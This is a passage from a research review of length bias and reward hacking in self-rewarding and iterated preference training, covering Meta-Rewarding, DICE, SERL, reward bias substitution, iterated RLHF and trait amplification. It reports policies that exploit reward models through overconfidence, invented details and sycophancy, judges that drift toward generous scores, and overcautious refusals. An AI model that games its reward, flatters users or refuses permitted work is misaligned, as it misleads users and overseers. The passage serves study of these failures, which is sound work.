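Between the first and fourth rounds of Meta-Rewarding, mean answer length rose by only 54 characters, about 3%, while the win rate rose by more than 11 points. The Arena-Hard score rose from 20.6% for the original Llama model to 29.1%, again with almost no change in length. So a model can label its own answers for four rounds and improve without becoming much wordier.

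The rule did not hold length steady at a constant strength, however. With $\rho = 0.32$, answers grew by 52 characters in round two and 63 in round three. The team then tried several values in round four, starting from 2,064 characters:

| ρ in round four | Length after round four | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rule off) | 2,212 | +148 |
| 0.3 | 2,127 | +63 |
| 0.35 | 2,067 | +3 |
| 0.4 | 2,003 | −61 |

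At a $\rho$ of about 0.3, each of the three rounds added 50 to 65 characters. If that continued, ten rounds would add around 600 characters, or 30%. The final length of 2,003 characters depended on a stronger setting in the last round. The team reports no win rates for the three weaker settings, so we don't know whether the extra length would have helped or hurt.

When the team applied the same rule to the Self-Rewarding run's fourth round, with $\rho$ set to 0.3, mean length fell from 1,967 characters to 1,806, whereas Meta-Rewarding's rose by 63. With the rule off, Self-Rewarding's answers grew by 96 characters and Meta-Rewarding's by 148. Training the judge may have strengthened its preference for long answers, or it may have changed the distribution of scores so that the tiers contained fewer short answers to choose from. The within-prompt correlation between score and length in each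 round would help distinguish these explanations, but Wu and colleagues did not report it. The two runs also started round four from different policies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

For Self-Rewarding, strengthening the rule by raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.3 left the length-controlled win rate almost unchanged, at 35.8%, but lowered the raw win rate from 35.4% to 32.0%. Dropping every pair with a chosen answer over 2,500 characters gave a length-controlled win rate of 32.9%, lower than with the rule.

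Self-Rewarding's length also stayed nearly flat in rounds two and three with the rule off. The growth that Yuan and colleagues saw is therefore not inevitable when a model judges itself. Their Llama 2 model started at 1,092 characters, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at about 1,900 and may have had less to gain from writing more. The choice of checkpoint could also matter. The team working with Llama 3 trained for ten passes over the data in each round but kept the model from an earlier pass, in some rounds the first or second, which limits any drift.

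Using a strong outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B, instead of the self-judge to select answer pairs in round one gave a lower length-controlled win rate, 24.6% compared with 27.9%. Wu and colleagues suspect that Starling's length bias is the cause, which fits the growth in answer length that Liu and colleagues saw when Starling labelled their repeated DPO runs.

### What drifted in the judging

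The model's judging changed a great deal, while answer length stayed almost flat. The table shows the meta-judge's choices in the two rounds that used it.

| Meta-judge's preference | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| For the judgment that gave the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| For the judgment shown first, when scores were equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |
| For the judgment shown first, when scores differed | 41.1% | 56.2% |
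| For the judgment shown first, all comparisons | 43.9% | 68.1% |

The meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score in 97.7% of cases, which is a strong bias because a generous judgment isn't necessarily more accurate than a strict one. The bias probably grew through a feedback loop. In round one, the meta-judge picked the higher-scoring judgment somewhat more often than not, so the chosen judgments tended to contain higher scores. DPO then trained the model to write judgments like those. The same weights also serve as the meta-judge, and after one round it picked the higher score almost every time. Position bias grew as well, although the team had tried to prevent it by showing each pair in both orders and weighting the results.

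The judge's scores rose accordingly, from a mean of 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. The team had each version of the judge score the original Llama model's answers to the same set of prompts, so better writing cannot explain the rise.

A uniform rise in scores would do no harm, because only the differences between scores determine the preference pairs. But scores cannot exceed 5, so a rise can shrink those differences. If every score rose by 0.6 up to that maximum, answers that had scored 4.0 and 4.8 would score 4.6 and 5.0, halving the gap between them. The judge could still partly separate good answers, because it began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9 even though the prompt asked for whole points.

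Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in rounds one and two. In the last two rounds, they trained only on pairs of answers. They say that position bias in the meta-judge hindered further progress in round three, and that rising scores made it harder to tell answers apart. The judge still changed in the last two rounds, because it shared weights with the actor, which they kept training.

The judge's agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before the first round and 57.7%, 66.6%, 63.4% and 63.0% after rounds one to four, so it ended almost where it started. Its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 51.5% to 57.4% on one test, but that test had only 170 pairs, so the sampling error on each figure is about four points. GPT-4 also determined the AlpacaEval win rates, so the policy may have become better at satisfying GPT-4 while its own judging became no better at predicting what people prefer. Wu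 and colleagues attribute the decline after round two to a growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written ones in the test.

Meta-judging has not proved to be a general fix for judge bias either. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Ma and colleagues in which meta-judging reduced position bias only modestly compared with a single judge.

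### Labelling with the implicit reward

A policy trained with DPO can also label its answers with its implicit reward, without writing any judgments. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used this reward to label the policy's next batch of answers. Their method, DICE, samples 16 answers to each prompt and pairs the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one.

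In the first batch, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Part of that gap may be an artefact of summing over tokens, because DICE scores answers the current policy has just written.

To correct the labels, the team subtracts a length penalty from the reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)} - \alpha L$$

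Here $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current policy, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the one before it and $L$ is the length in characters. An automatic search finds the $\alpha$ that brings the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. With $\alpha = 0.023$, the difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21. The search needs only the stored rewards and lengths, so a developer can repeat it in every round without training a policy for each value of $\alpha$.

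The table shows one round of training from Zephyr-7B, using only the policy's own answers.

| Correction | Mean length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 13.3% |
| Penalty on the labels, α = 0.023 | 2,109 | 18.9% |
| Penalty on the labels, α = 0.046 | 876 | 14.4% |
| Length term in the DPO loss, 0.02 | 2,629 | 16.3% |
| Length term in the DPO loss, 0.05 | 2,030 | 16.0% |

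Doubling the penalty cut the answers to less than half the length and removed most of the gain. At similar lengths, correcting the labels gave a better policy than the length-regularised loss from Park and colleagues. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' experiment with PairRM, however, the length term in the loss had done better. The results probably differ because DICE fitted its penalty to the labels until the length gap disappeared.

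DICE corrects only the labels, since the penalty is not part of the implicit reward. But the policy trained on those labels supplies the next round's implicit reward, so the correction can influence the next labeller. If balanced labels stop the policy from favouring longer answers, the next uncorrected gap should be smaller than 1,031, and the search should select a smaller $\alpha$. Tracking both from round to round would measure drift in the labeller with little extra computation.

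Even with balanced labels, performance fell in the third round. In their main runs, Chen, Liu and colleagues also mixed in pairs from the original preference data to stop the policy from relying too heavily on its own labels. The length-controlled win rate over the three rounds was 19.0%, 20.7% and 14.0% for Zephyr, and 25.1%, 27.6% and 20.6% for a Llama-3-8B policy. The team suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may have caused the fall.

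They also had the same policies score answers with the five-point prompt from Self-Rewarding. The search found the smallest length gap at $\alpha = 0$, so they applied no correction. This is weaker evidence of an unbiased judge than it looks, because scores from 0 to 5 produce many ties, and even a tiny penalty would decide every tie in favour of the shorter answer. The search may have stopped at zero because any penalty overcorrected.

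### Scaling a win by the length ratio

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to the judge as well as the labels. It trains Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with the model again acting as both actor and judge. The model writes four answers to each prompt and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is based on how many of these comparisons it wins.

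Each win counts in proportion to

$$\frac{L_{\text{loser}}}{L_{\text{winner}}}$$

and counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's. Against a 1,000-character answer, a win by a 1,100-character one counts as 0.91 and a win by a 900-character one as 1.11. A win by a 1,300-character answer counts for nothing, and so does a win by a 700-character one. An answer much longer or much shorter than all its rivals therefore earns no reward, even if it is the best of the four.

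The scaling can offset only a mild length preference. Take two equally good answers, one $c$ times as long as the other, and let the judge pick the longer one with probability $p$. The longer answer earns $p/c$ on average and the shorter one $(1-p)\,c$. These are equal when

$$p = \frac{c^2}{1+c^2}$$

When one answer is 10% longer than its rival, the reward still favours length if the judge picks the longer answer more than about 55% of the time, the break-even point.

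The judge also receives a reward for each verdict, +1 if the answer it picked has the higher total reward of the two and −1 if that answer has the lower one. Because those totals include the length scaling, the judge learns to agree with a length-adjusted ranking. Suppose the 1,100-character answer and the 1,000-character one each win two of their four comparisons. Considering only this pair, the shorter answer's total is 2.2 and the longer one's is 1.8, so training reinforces the verdicts for the shorter answer. If the longer answer wins three of the four, its total is 2.7 and the shorter one's is 1.1, so training reinforces the verdicts for the longer answer.

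The judge's reward measures how consistent its verdicts are with the ranking, not whether the ranking is right. It can correct a weak preference for length but strengthen a strong one. During training, the average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6, which means about 80% of verdicts agreed with the ranking.

Ou and colleagues tested the length scaling by removing it in a summarisation run. The average output soon passed 1,000 tokens, close to the limit of 1,024, while with the scaling it stayed near 600. The outputs grew even though the judge's prompt listed conciseness as a criterion and included an instruction not to let length influence the comparison. SERL also has no KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference policy.

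On AlpacaEval, SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%, while its answers shortened from 3,100 characters to 3,017. Without the reward for the judge, the win rate reached only 54.5%. When the order of answers wasn't alternated, the judge came to favor whichever answer came second. These runs lasted only dozens of training steps, so they don't show how the judge would behave in longer training.

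### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding on a newer model

Ou and colleagues also reran the two older methods on Qwen3-8B. They used the original settings but left out the initial fine-tuning on human data, so these are not exact replications. The results on AlpacaEval were:

| Round | Self-Rewarding: length | Win rate | Meta-Rewarding: length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,100 | 52.4% | 3,100 | 52.4% |
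| 1 | 3,074 | 51.3% | 3,081 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 3,006 | 50.0% | 2,642 | 53.8% |
| 3 | 3,159 | 51.2% | 2,664 | 53.8% |
| 4 | – | – | 2,617 | 52.5% |

Neither Self-Rewarding nor Meta-Rewarding made answers much longer. Self-Rewarding never beat the starting model, and Meta-Rewarding's early lead had almost disappeared by round four. Meta-Rewarding's large improvement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct may have depended on the initial judging examples, or on that model having more room to improve.

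Lengths changed differently on other tasks. For story continuations, the prompt asked for about 200 words, or roughly 1,200 characters. The starting model averaged 1,369 characters, SERL 1,654, Self-Rewarding 1,887 and Meta-Rewarding 2,189. On news summaries, the starting model averaged 1,066, and Meta-Rewarding again wrote the longest of the three methods, at 1,441. With Meta-Rewarding's rule, general answers were 16% shorter than the starting model's and stories were 60% longer, so a developer can't reuse a value of $\rho$ on another task without measuring length again.

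## When a length penalty shifts the bias to another feature

Most of the teams described so far judged their corrections by answer length, win rates and standard test scores, which can miss changes in other traits. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a length penalty and then measured traits that the penalty did not target. They were looking for a failure they call reward bias substitution, in which a correction removes one bias from the reward and the policy learns to exploit a correlated feature instead.

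### Shorter answers and lower accuracy

The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward came from a fixed 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, with an additive penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8 and used four random seeds at each value, for a total of twelve runs of 600 steps each.

They then tested the policies' knowledge in two ways. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a policy only has to pick a letter. For 1,000 TriviaQA questions, it had to write its own answer and state the probability that the answer was right. The team used these probabilities to calculate the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers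 from wrong ones. They tested sycophancy by challenging the policy's answers and counting how often it gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
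| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers given up when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

At $\lambda = 8$ the policy still recognised correct answers on MMLU but produced far fewer correct answers on TriviaQA. Training without a penalty barely changed accuracy, confidence or AUROC, so the penalty caused the damage. Sycophancy did not change significantly. The original model already gave up 65% of its correct answers when challenged, which may have left little room for the rate to rise.

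Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell. The fall in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that change and the rise in stated confidence for 0.04, although the team describes the result as overconfidence. Rescaling the stated probabilities could close the gap on average, but it would not restore the accuracy or the AUROC.

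The four runs at $\lambda = 8$ also seem to have differed widely. The 95% interval for their TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error would be only about ±0.03, so most of that width must come from differences between seeds.

The strength of the penalty also matters. At $\lambda = 4$, answers averaged 188 tokens, close to the original 192, and the shifts in accuracy and calibration were too small to be clearly significant. Lamparth and colleagues think four seeds were too few to detect the effect at this setting. That is plausible, since accuracy did move in the same direction. But the clear damage came only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. A developer who wanted only to cancel a length preference would have chosen a penalty closer to $\lambda = 4$.

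### Does the penalty remove hedging?

The proposed explanation is that the penalty discourages hedging. A model that is unsure can add qualifications and alternatives, which lengthen its answer and so increase the penalty. Reward models also tend to favour confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Leng and colleagues (2025) in which reward models scored otherwise identical answers higher when they were followed by a higher stated confidence. They also cite *One Bias After Another* for cases where reward models scored confident wrong answers above hedged correct ones. Dropping the hedges would then both shorten answers and raise their scores.

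The covariance rule makes part of this argument precise. It holds for any measurable feature $f$ of an answer, so it can predict what a penalty of $\alpha$ per token does to features other than length. Applying the rule with and without the penalty and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{penalised}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unpenalised}}[f] \;\approx\; -\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(L, f)$$

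If longer answers to the same prompt contain more hedging, hedging covaries positively with length, and a length penalty reduces it. The penalty also reduces accuracy if longer answers are more often correct.

The reward model's preference for $f$ does not appear in the formula because it affects both policies equally and cancels. To first order, then, the penalty would reduce hedging even if the reward model neither rewarded nor penalized it. "Redirected pressure" is therefore a slightly misleading description, since the penalty changes whatever is correlated with length, and no pressure has to move from one feature to another.

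GRPO's rescaling of the rewards can shift optimization pressure to other features. If a length correction leaves the rewards less spread out, the rescaling gives every remaining preference more weight. A large penalty may instead add spread and reduce that weight. We can't tell from the experiment which happened. The penalty was also too strong for the first-order formula to predict more than a direction, since at $\lambda = 8$ a 50-token difference changed the reward by 4 points, or 200 times $\beta$.

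The penalty lowered accuracy and raised stated confidence, but the data don't show that a loss of hedging was the cause. The team did not count hedges in the policies' answers. They also did not test whether the reward model favoured the more confident of those answers, although they expect that regressing its scores on stated confidence, controlling for length, would show that it did. The TriviaQA test also measures hedging only indirectly. A guess and a probability take few words under any penalty, so whatever the policy learned about writing shorter chat answers must have carried over to a different kind of task.

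The loss of hedging also explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because removing "I'm not certain, but" from a correct answer leaves it correct. Accuracy may instead have fallen because the penalised policies refused to answer more often. The team did not measure refusals but considers this unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with the correct ones and did not use the reward model's measure of quality. That doesn't rule refusals out, because such a grader would mark a refusal as wrong.

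A length penalty may shift the bias towards refusals. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained three 7- and 8-billion-parameter policies with the length penalty that Singhal and colleagues had used. The policies' win rate still fell late in training, and Miao and colleagues traced the remaining problem to over-cautious refusals. They showed this through examples and did not compare refusal rates with an unpenalised policy. Refusals can be short, and too much caution is nearly the opposite of overconfidence, so a length penalty need not make a policy sound more certain.

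The bias could also have shifted to invented facts. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited the same Skywork reward model by rewriting answers without changing their length. Lamparth and colleagues report that 10 of the 17 changes examined raised the reward model's score even though a judge model rated them worse. These included triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official, and invented supporting details. If the penalised policies had learned to invent details, that would explain their lower factual accuracy more directly than a change in tone would, but nobody has checked whether they did.

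### Sorting the outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality rose or fell, and whether the average value of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it does not affect true quality when the prompt and the other features are held fixed.

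| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

If a length correction improves the answers but also makes the policy more flattering, the added flattery is easy to miss because the overall result is better. If quality falls instead and no other spurious feature changes, the correction has probably removed something useful along with the padding.

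To follow up on suspected overcorrection, the developer can repeat the training with weaker versions of the same correction. If one of them beats the original reward, the correction was just too strong. If none does, length itself provided useful information and no setting will help. In the GRPO experiment, halving the penalty from 8 to 4 recovered most of the lost accuracy but did not beat training without a penalty. Two settings are too few to tell which explanation applies.

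The team classifies the policies trained at $\lambda = 8$ as harmful substitution, taking TriviaQA accuracy as true quality and stated confidence as the spurious feature. This fits the definitions, but they do not require the second feature to have caused the loss of quality. If the penalty lowered accuracy in some other way and confidence happened to rise slightly, the label would be the same. "Harmful substitution" and "overcorrection with a side effect" can therefore describe the same result.

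The classification also ignores the direction of the change. A correction that improved answers and also made the policy less sycophantic would still count as a contaminated success. Because no average stays exactly constant in real experiments, a change counts only if it exceeds the statistical noise. To reduce the chance of missing real substitutions, the team does not adjust for the number of features tested. A developer who measures more features is therefore less likely to be able to claim a clean success, even if the correction has no real side effects.

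### Why tests on fixed answers cannot identify the outcome

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers (the audit distribution), as in RewardBench and RM-Bench. During training, however, the reward model scores answers that the policy writes (the policy distribution). The two distributions can differ, and the paper's main theorem is that no score calculated from the audit answers can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every audit answer.

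The proof constructs one set of audit results that is compatible with all four outcomes. Give each answer three numbers, for length, confidence and quality (in the proof they are simply three features). True quality is the third number. The original reward adds up all three, and the correction removes length:

$$r = \text{length} + \text{confidence} + \text{quality}, \qquad r' = \text{confidence} + \text{quality}$$

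In the audit answers, the three numbers are independent and normally distributed, so any test on these answers will show that the correction removes the effect of length and changes nothing else.

Now train from four different reference policies. In each, the numbers again follow a normal distribution, but length is correlated with confidence and quality in different ways. The covariance rule is exact in this setting, so removing length from the reward changes the mean of each other feature by minus its covariance with length, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the results are:

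| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit answers are the same in every row, so every audit score is the same too. Only the reference policy differs, and the audit contains no information about it. (The full proof also cuts off extreme values to keep the rewards bounded, which doesn't affect the outcomes.)

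Policy C shows again that substitution can happen without a transfer of pressure. Its longer answers were slightly better and more confident, so quality and confidence both fall, but neither change causes the other.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. Lamparth and colleagues wrote in the abstract on the paper's ICML listing that the different outcomes "produce identical observables". A later version of the abstract has "can produce", which fits the proof better.

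The result also depends on the audit answers not being sampled from the reference policy. If a developer samples them from that policy and knows $\beta$, the exact solution from the first section gives each answer's probability after training. The developer can then estimate both trained policies without training either, by weighting the answers once by $e^{r/\beta}$ and once by $e^{r'/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy almost never produces, because the sample will contain few or none of them. For a mild correction, though, the check takes little compute and most developers could run it.

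A good audit score is evidence that a reward model will work, but it isn't proof of what a particular correction will do to a particular policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then optimised policies against each one. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of picking the best of several samples and 0.61 with the results of PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce noticeably different policies. In a smaller comparison by Ivison and colleagues (2024), the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest of four policies, but the policies' averages were within 1.2 points of each other and each came from a single run.

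### What measuring the policies adds

A second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every relevant spurious feature in the answers of both trained policies. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these quantities. The theorem also covers corrections to the DPO loss or the preference data, since it only compares the policies before and after the correction.

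Both kinds of measurement are hard to obtain. True quality can't be measured directly for most open-ended requests, so developers have to rely on a test or a judge. The team recommends a judge whose criteria are independent of the reward used in training, because a judge that shares the reward's mistakes will give the policy high scores for exploiting them.

The larger problem is that the comparison covers only the features on its list. A developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can learn that none of the three replaced the original bias, but formatting or invented detail might have. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and advise claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel". The comparison also uses averages, so it could miss a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones if its mean confidence stayed the same.

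The team suggests measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy after a short training run or after choosing the best of several samples, using at least two reference policies from different model families. They chose sycophancy partly because of their analysis of 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged that all of these users were in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the user's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt.

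If that pattern held within a policy's own samples, a length penalty would make the policy endorse users more often. The pattern may not hold for every form of sycophancy. When the same models gave a separate one-word verdict on who was at fault, whether they sided with the user was not reliably related to the length of their replies. Beigi and colleagues (2026) found a link in the opposite direction. A policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for verbosity also became more sycophantic, and one trained to exploit its preference for sycophancy also became more verbose. A developer therefore has to measure the relation on the policy in question rather than assume its direction.

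### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, including many of the length corrections described above. None of the 30 reports the evidence that the second theorem requires for a claim of success.

- In five works, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, post-hoc calibration and the probe from *One Bias After Another*, the evidence comes from the team's own re-evaluation with 64 answers per prompt.
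- Twelve others tested trained policies and found an improvement, but did not measure changes across a stated list of other spurious features. Their results are compatible with either success or contaminated success, and the team adds that even harmful substitution remains possible, presumably because a win rate is an imperfect measure of true quality.
- The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction changed the quality of a trained policy's answers.

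None of the 30 measured how confident the trained policies were, which is a gap given the GRPO result and the evidence that reward models favour confidence. Many of the teams used length-controlled AlpacaEval, which tests the trained policy's own answers, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it. But a win rate can't show which traits changed during training.

The survey establishes that the literature on length corrections doesn't show how often substitution happens. It doesn't establish that these corrections failed. The 30 works predate the standard that Lamparth and colleagues proposed, and even a perfect correction would count as uncertified if its developers had not measured the other features. The twelve works with improved policies are better evidence than the headline of "none" suggests.

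### How far the experiment can be generalised

The team demonstrated substitution in training with only one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. A single judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded all the TriviaQA answers. The team itself recommends testing at least one more reference policy, from another model family, because their first theorem implies that the same penalty could have a different effect on a policy whose longer answers have other characteristics.

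Training also cut answers off at 256 tokens. The unpenalised policy averaged 204 tokens, so it had little room to grow, and the experiment can't test what a penalty does when answers would otherwise get much longer. In the chat experiments with GR³, unpenalised GRPO at least doubled the length of the answers. A penalty there would mostly remove text that training had added, whereas at $\lambda = 8$ the Llama policy had to shorten the kind of answers it already wrote.

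Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with another model. The nearest separate test is *side effects of length penalty in rl* (2026), in which Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on maths with GRPO and a length penalty. Their main concern was that a model penalised for length would leave important steps out of its written reasoning. To test this, they gave the models MMLU questions with a hint and checked whether the reasoning faithfully described how the models had used the hint. Faithfulness increased, contrary to earlier work. They also found some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing that worried them much. The task and the traits they measured differ from those in the TriviaQA experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that the harm from a length penalty depends on the setting.

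A fixed penalty also differs from a length-debiased reward model. In the first-order formula, removing a bonus of $b$ per token has the same side effects as adding a penalty of $b$ per token. If the original bonus was small, removing it should change confidence and accuracy only slightly. The penalty at $\lambda = 8$ was probably much larger than any bonus the Skywork model gave for length, since answers grew by only 12 tokens without the penalty. In a two-head model such as ODIN, the discarded length head may also capture hedging or thoroughness. No one has measured stated confidence in a policy trained on ODIN's quality score.

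Lamparth and colleagues expect the problem to matter most when developers correct one bias after another, since each correction could create the bias that the next one has to fix. They didn't test this in their experiment, because they trained each policy only once, with an unchanged reward model, and didn't use the policies' answers as training data for a later round.

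## Whether drift carries over from one round to the next

Each round of training produces a changed policy, labelled answers and, in some schemes, a retrained feedback model. The next round can build on any of these, so errors in them can carry over. Two studies varied what passed from round to round, one tracking errors in the reward model and the other tracking traits such as sycophancy.

### Retraining the reward model on fresh labels

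Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated RLHF for four rounds. In place of human labellers they used a fixed reward model of 7 billion parameters, whose verdicts they treated as the truth. They call it the gold reward model. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold model picks the better answer.
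3. These labels train a much smaller reward model, which starts from the same checkpoint every time.
4. PPO trains the policy against the small reward model for 6,000 steps.

The policy had 410 million parameters, and the small reward model had 70 or 160 million. Over-optimisation sets in when the policy's score from the small model keeps rising while its gold score falls. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. Fresh labels should help because they cover the kinds of answers the previous reward model scored wrongly.

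The team compared several ways of carrying things over:

| What carries over | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest batch, all batches so far, or a sample from each batch that keeps the total fixed |
| Reward models | The latest one, the mean score of all so far, the lowest score of any, or one model with their weights averaged |
| Policy | Restart from the original model, continue from the last policy, or start from a mixture of the last round's first and final weights |

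Training on all the batches and restarting the policy worked best. The gap between the two reward models' scores shrank over the rounds, but the gains levelled off after about three, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Using only the latest batch, or a sample, also prevented the collapse, though gold scores were lower. Combining reward models with 70 million parameters was no better than using the latest one, but with 160 million, taking the mean or the lowest score came close to training on all the data.

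Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse than restarted ones. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The reward model was not the main problem, since restarted policies improved every round with the same data sampling method. Mixing the weights gave steady improvement, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

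Restarting discards useful training along with the errors. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) found that periodically resetting a model to its pretrained state made its task score level off quickly. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$), which let policies move a long way in one round. A policy trained with a stronger KL penalty might be safer to continue from.

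### What fresh labels would do for length

Wolf and colleagues mention length bias as a common form of over-optimisation, but they tracked gold scores and KL divergence and did not report answer lengths. The covariance rule gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose the labeller gives equally good answers a bonus of $b^*$ per token, and the reward model trained in round $k$ gives $b^* + e_k$, where $e_k$ is its own error. If the spread of lengths stays constant, the total change in mean length after $K$ rounds is about

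$$\text{restarting:}\quad \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\beta}\,\big(b^* + e_K\big)$$

$$\text{continuing:}\quad \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\beta}\,\Big(K b^* + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k\Big)$$

If the labeller is length-debiased ($b^* = 0$) and retraining halves the reward model's error each round, then after ten rounds the restarted policy is affected only by the latest error, $e_1/512$, while the continued policy has accumulated almost $2e_1$. As with balanced labels, later reward models without a length preference would not undo the accumulated error, which may be part of why continued policies are so hard to repair.

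Fresh labels can't remove $b^*$, because the reward model learns $b^*$ from the labels. The gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so if it scored long answers higher, a policy whose answers grew longer would have scored higher too. A developer using AI feedback has the same problem unless some labels come from outside the feedback loop. Retraining a reward model on a judge's verdicts makes its scores more like the judge's, and so passes on the judge's bias toward length.

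Wolf and colleagues also discuss when such a loop would settle. They borrow the idea of a performatively stable model from work on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable in this sense if optimising a policy against it, labelling that policy's answers and retraining produces the same reward model. Known theorems guarantee steady convergence to such a point only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's answers. They say PPO generally violates this condition. A stable reward model could also still be biased, for example if it had learned a labeller's length preference perfectly.

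### Seven traits passed from model to model

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when models train on their predecessors' output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They trained a model to show one of seven traits: a mystical tone they call bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or misalignment, here meaning risky financial advice. This seed model then wrote the training data for the next model, and so on.

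GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model's answers to 12 prompts showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The team counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's. The three training methods were supervised training on answers to prompts, supervised training on free-form documents, and DPO. The team did not use every method on every trait.

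| Training | Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Original model | Traits mostly held steady or faded |
| Answers (hopelessness only) | Previous model | Much the same as when restarting |
| Documents | Original model | Amplification in 12 of 270 trials |
| Documents | Previous model | No clear amplification |
| DPO | Previous model | Strong growth in luck and bliss, moderate in misanthropy, very little in misalignment |
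| DPO | Original model | Mostly no growth |

Of the 12 document trials, five were for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the clearest examples, each model trained on only 30 documents. With 50 documents, the trait held steady or faded.

Amplification in supervised training on answers was also fragile. The luck trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth round. When the team repeated configurations that had shown amplification, using the same seed model but new random seeds, 43 of 170 runs amplified, and 36 of those were for the hopelessness trait. When they retrained the seed model too, only one of 170 runs amplified.

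Starting each round from the previous round's model therefore isn't enough to make a trait grow. It made traits grow reliably only with DPO, which also pushes the model away from the rejected answers.

### Why continuing mattered under DPO

In each DPO round, the chosen answers came from the newest model, $\pi_{k-1}$, and the rejected ones from the original model, $\pi_0$, with no judge comparing them. This rule represents users who always prefer the latest version.

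We can work out what this rule does if training reaches the minimum of the DPO loss. Given two answers, one from each model, the odds that a particular one came from the newer model depend on the ratio $\pi_{k-1}/\pi_0$ for each answer. The best implicit reward is the logarithm of that ratio, so the next policy is

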